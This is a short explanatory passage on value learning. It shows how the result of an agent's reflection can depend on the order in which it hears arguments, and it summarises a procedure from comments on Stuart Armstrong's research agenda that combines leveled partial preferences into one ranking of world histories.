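The result of reflection can also depend on the order in which an agent hears arguments. Suppose one argument doubles the value the agent places on fitness and another adds 10. Starting from 30, the agent ends at 70 if it hears the doubling argument first and at 80 if it hears the adding argument first. Even someone who knew the rule exactly would have to decide which order to use. They would also have to decide which changes count as reflection, for example whether it was reflection when a reminder led some people to choose public transport.

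*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a procedure that makes some of these decisions explicit. The procedure starts with partial preferences, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, together with the mental model the person was using. It sorts these preferences into levels, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones. It then combines them from the top down, updating itself after each level, to produce a single ranking of possible histories of the world.

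An experimenter could plant partial preferences in an agent and check that the procedure combines them as intended. To check whether the agent would endorse the result after reflection, the experimenter would also have to plant a rule for reflection. Nobody can directly observe such a rule in a person, and many different rules could explain every change of mind the person has had so far but predict different future ones.
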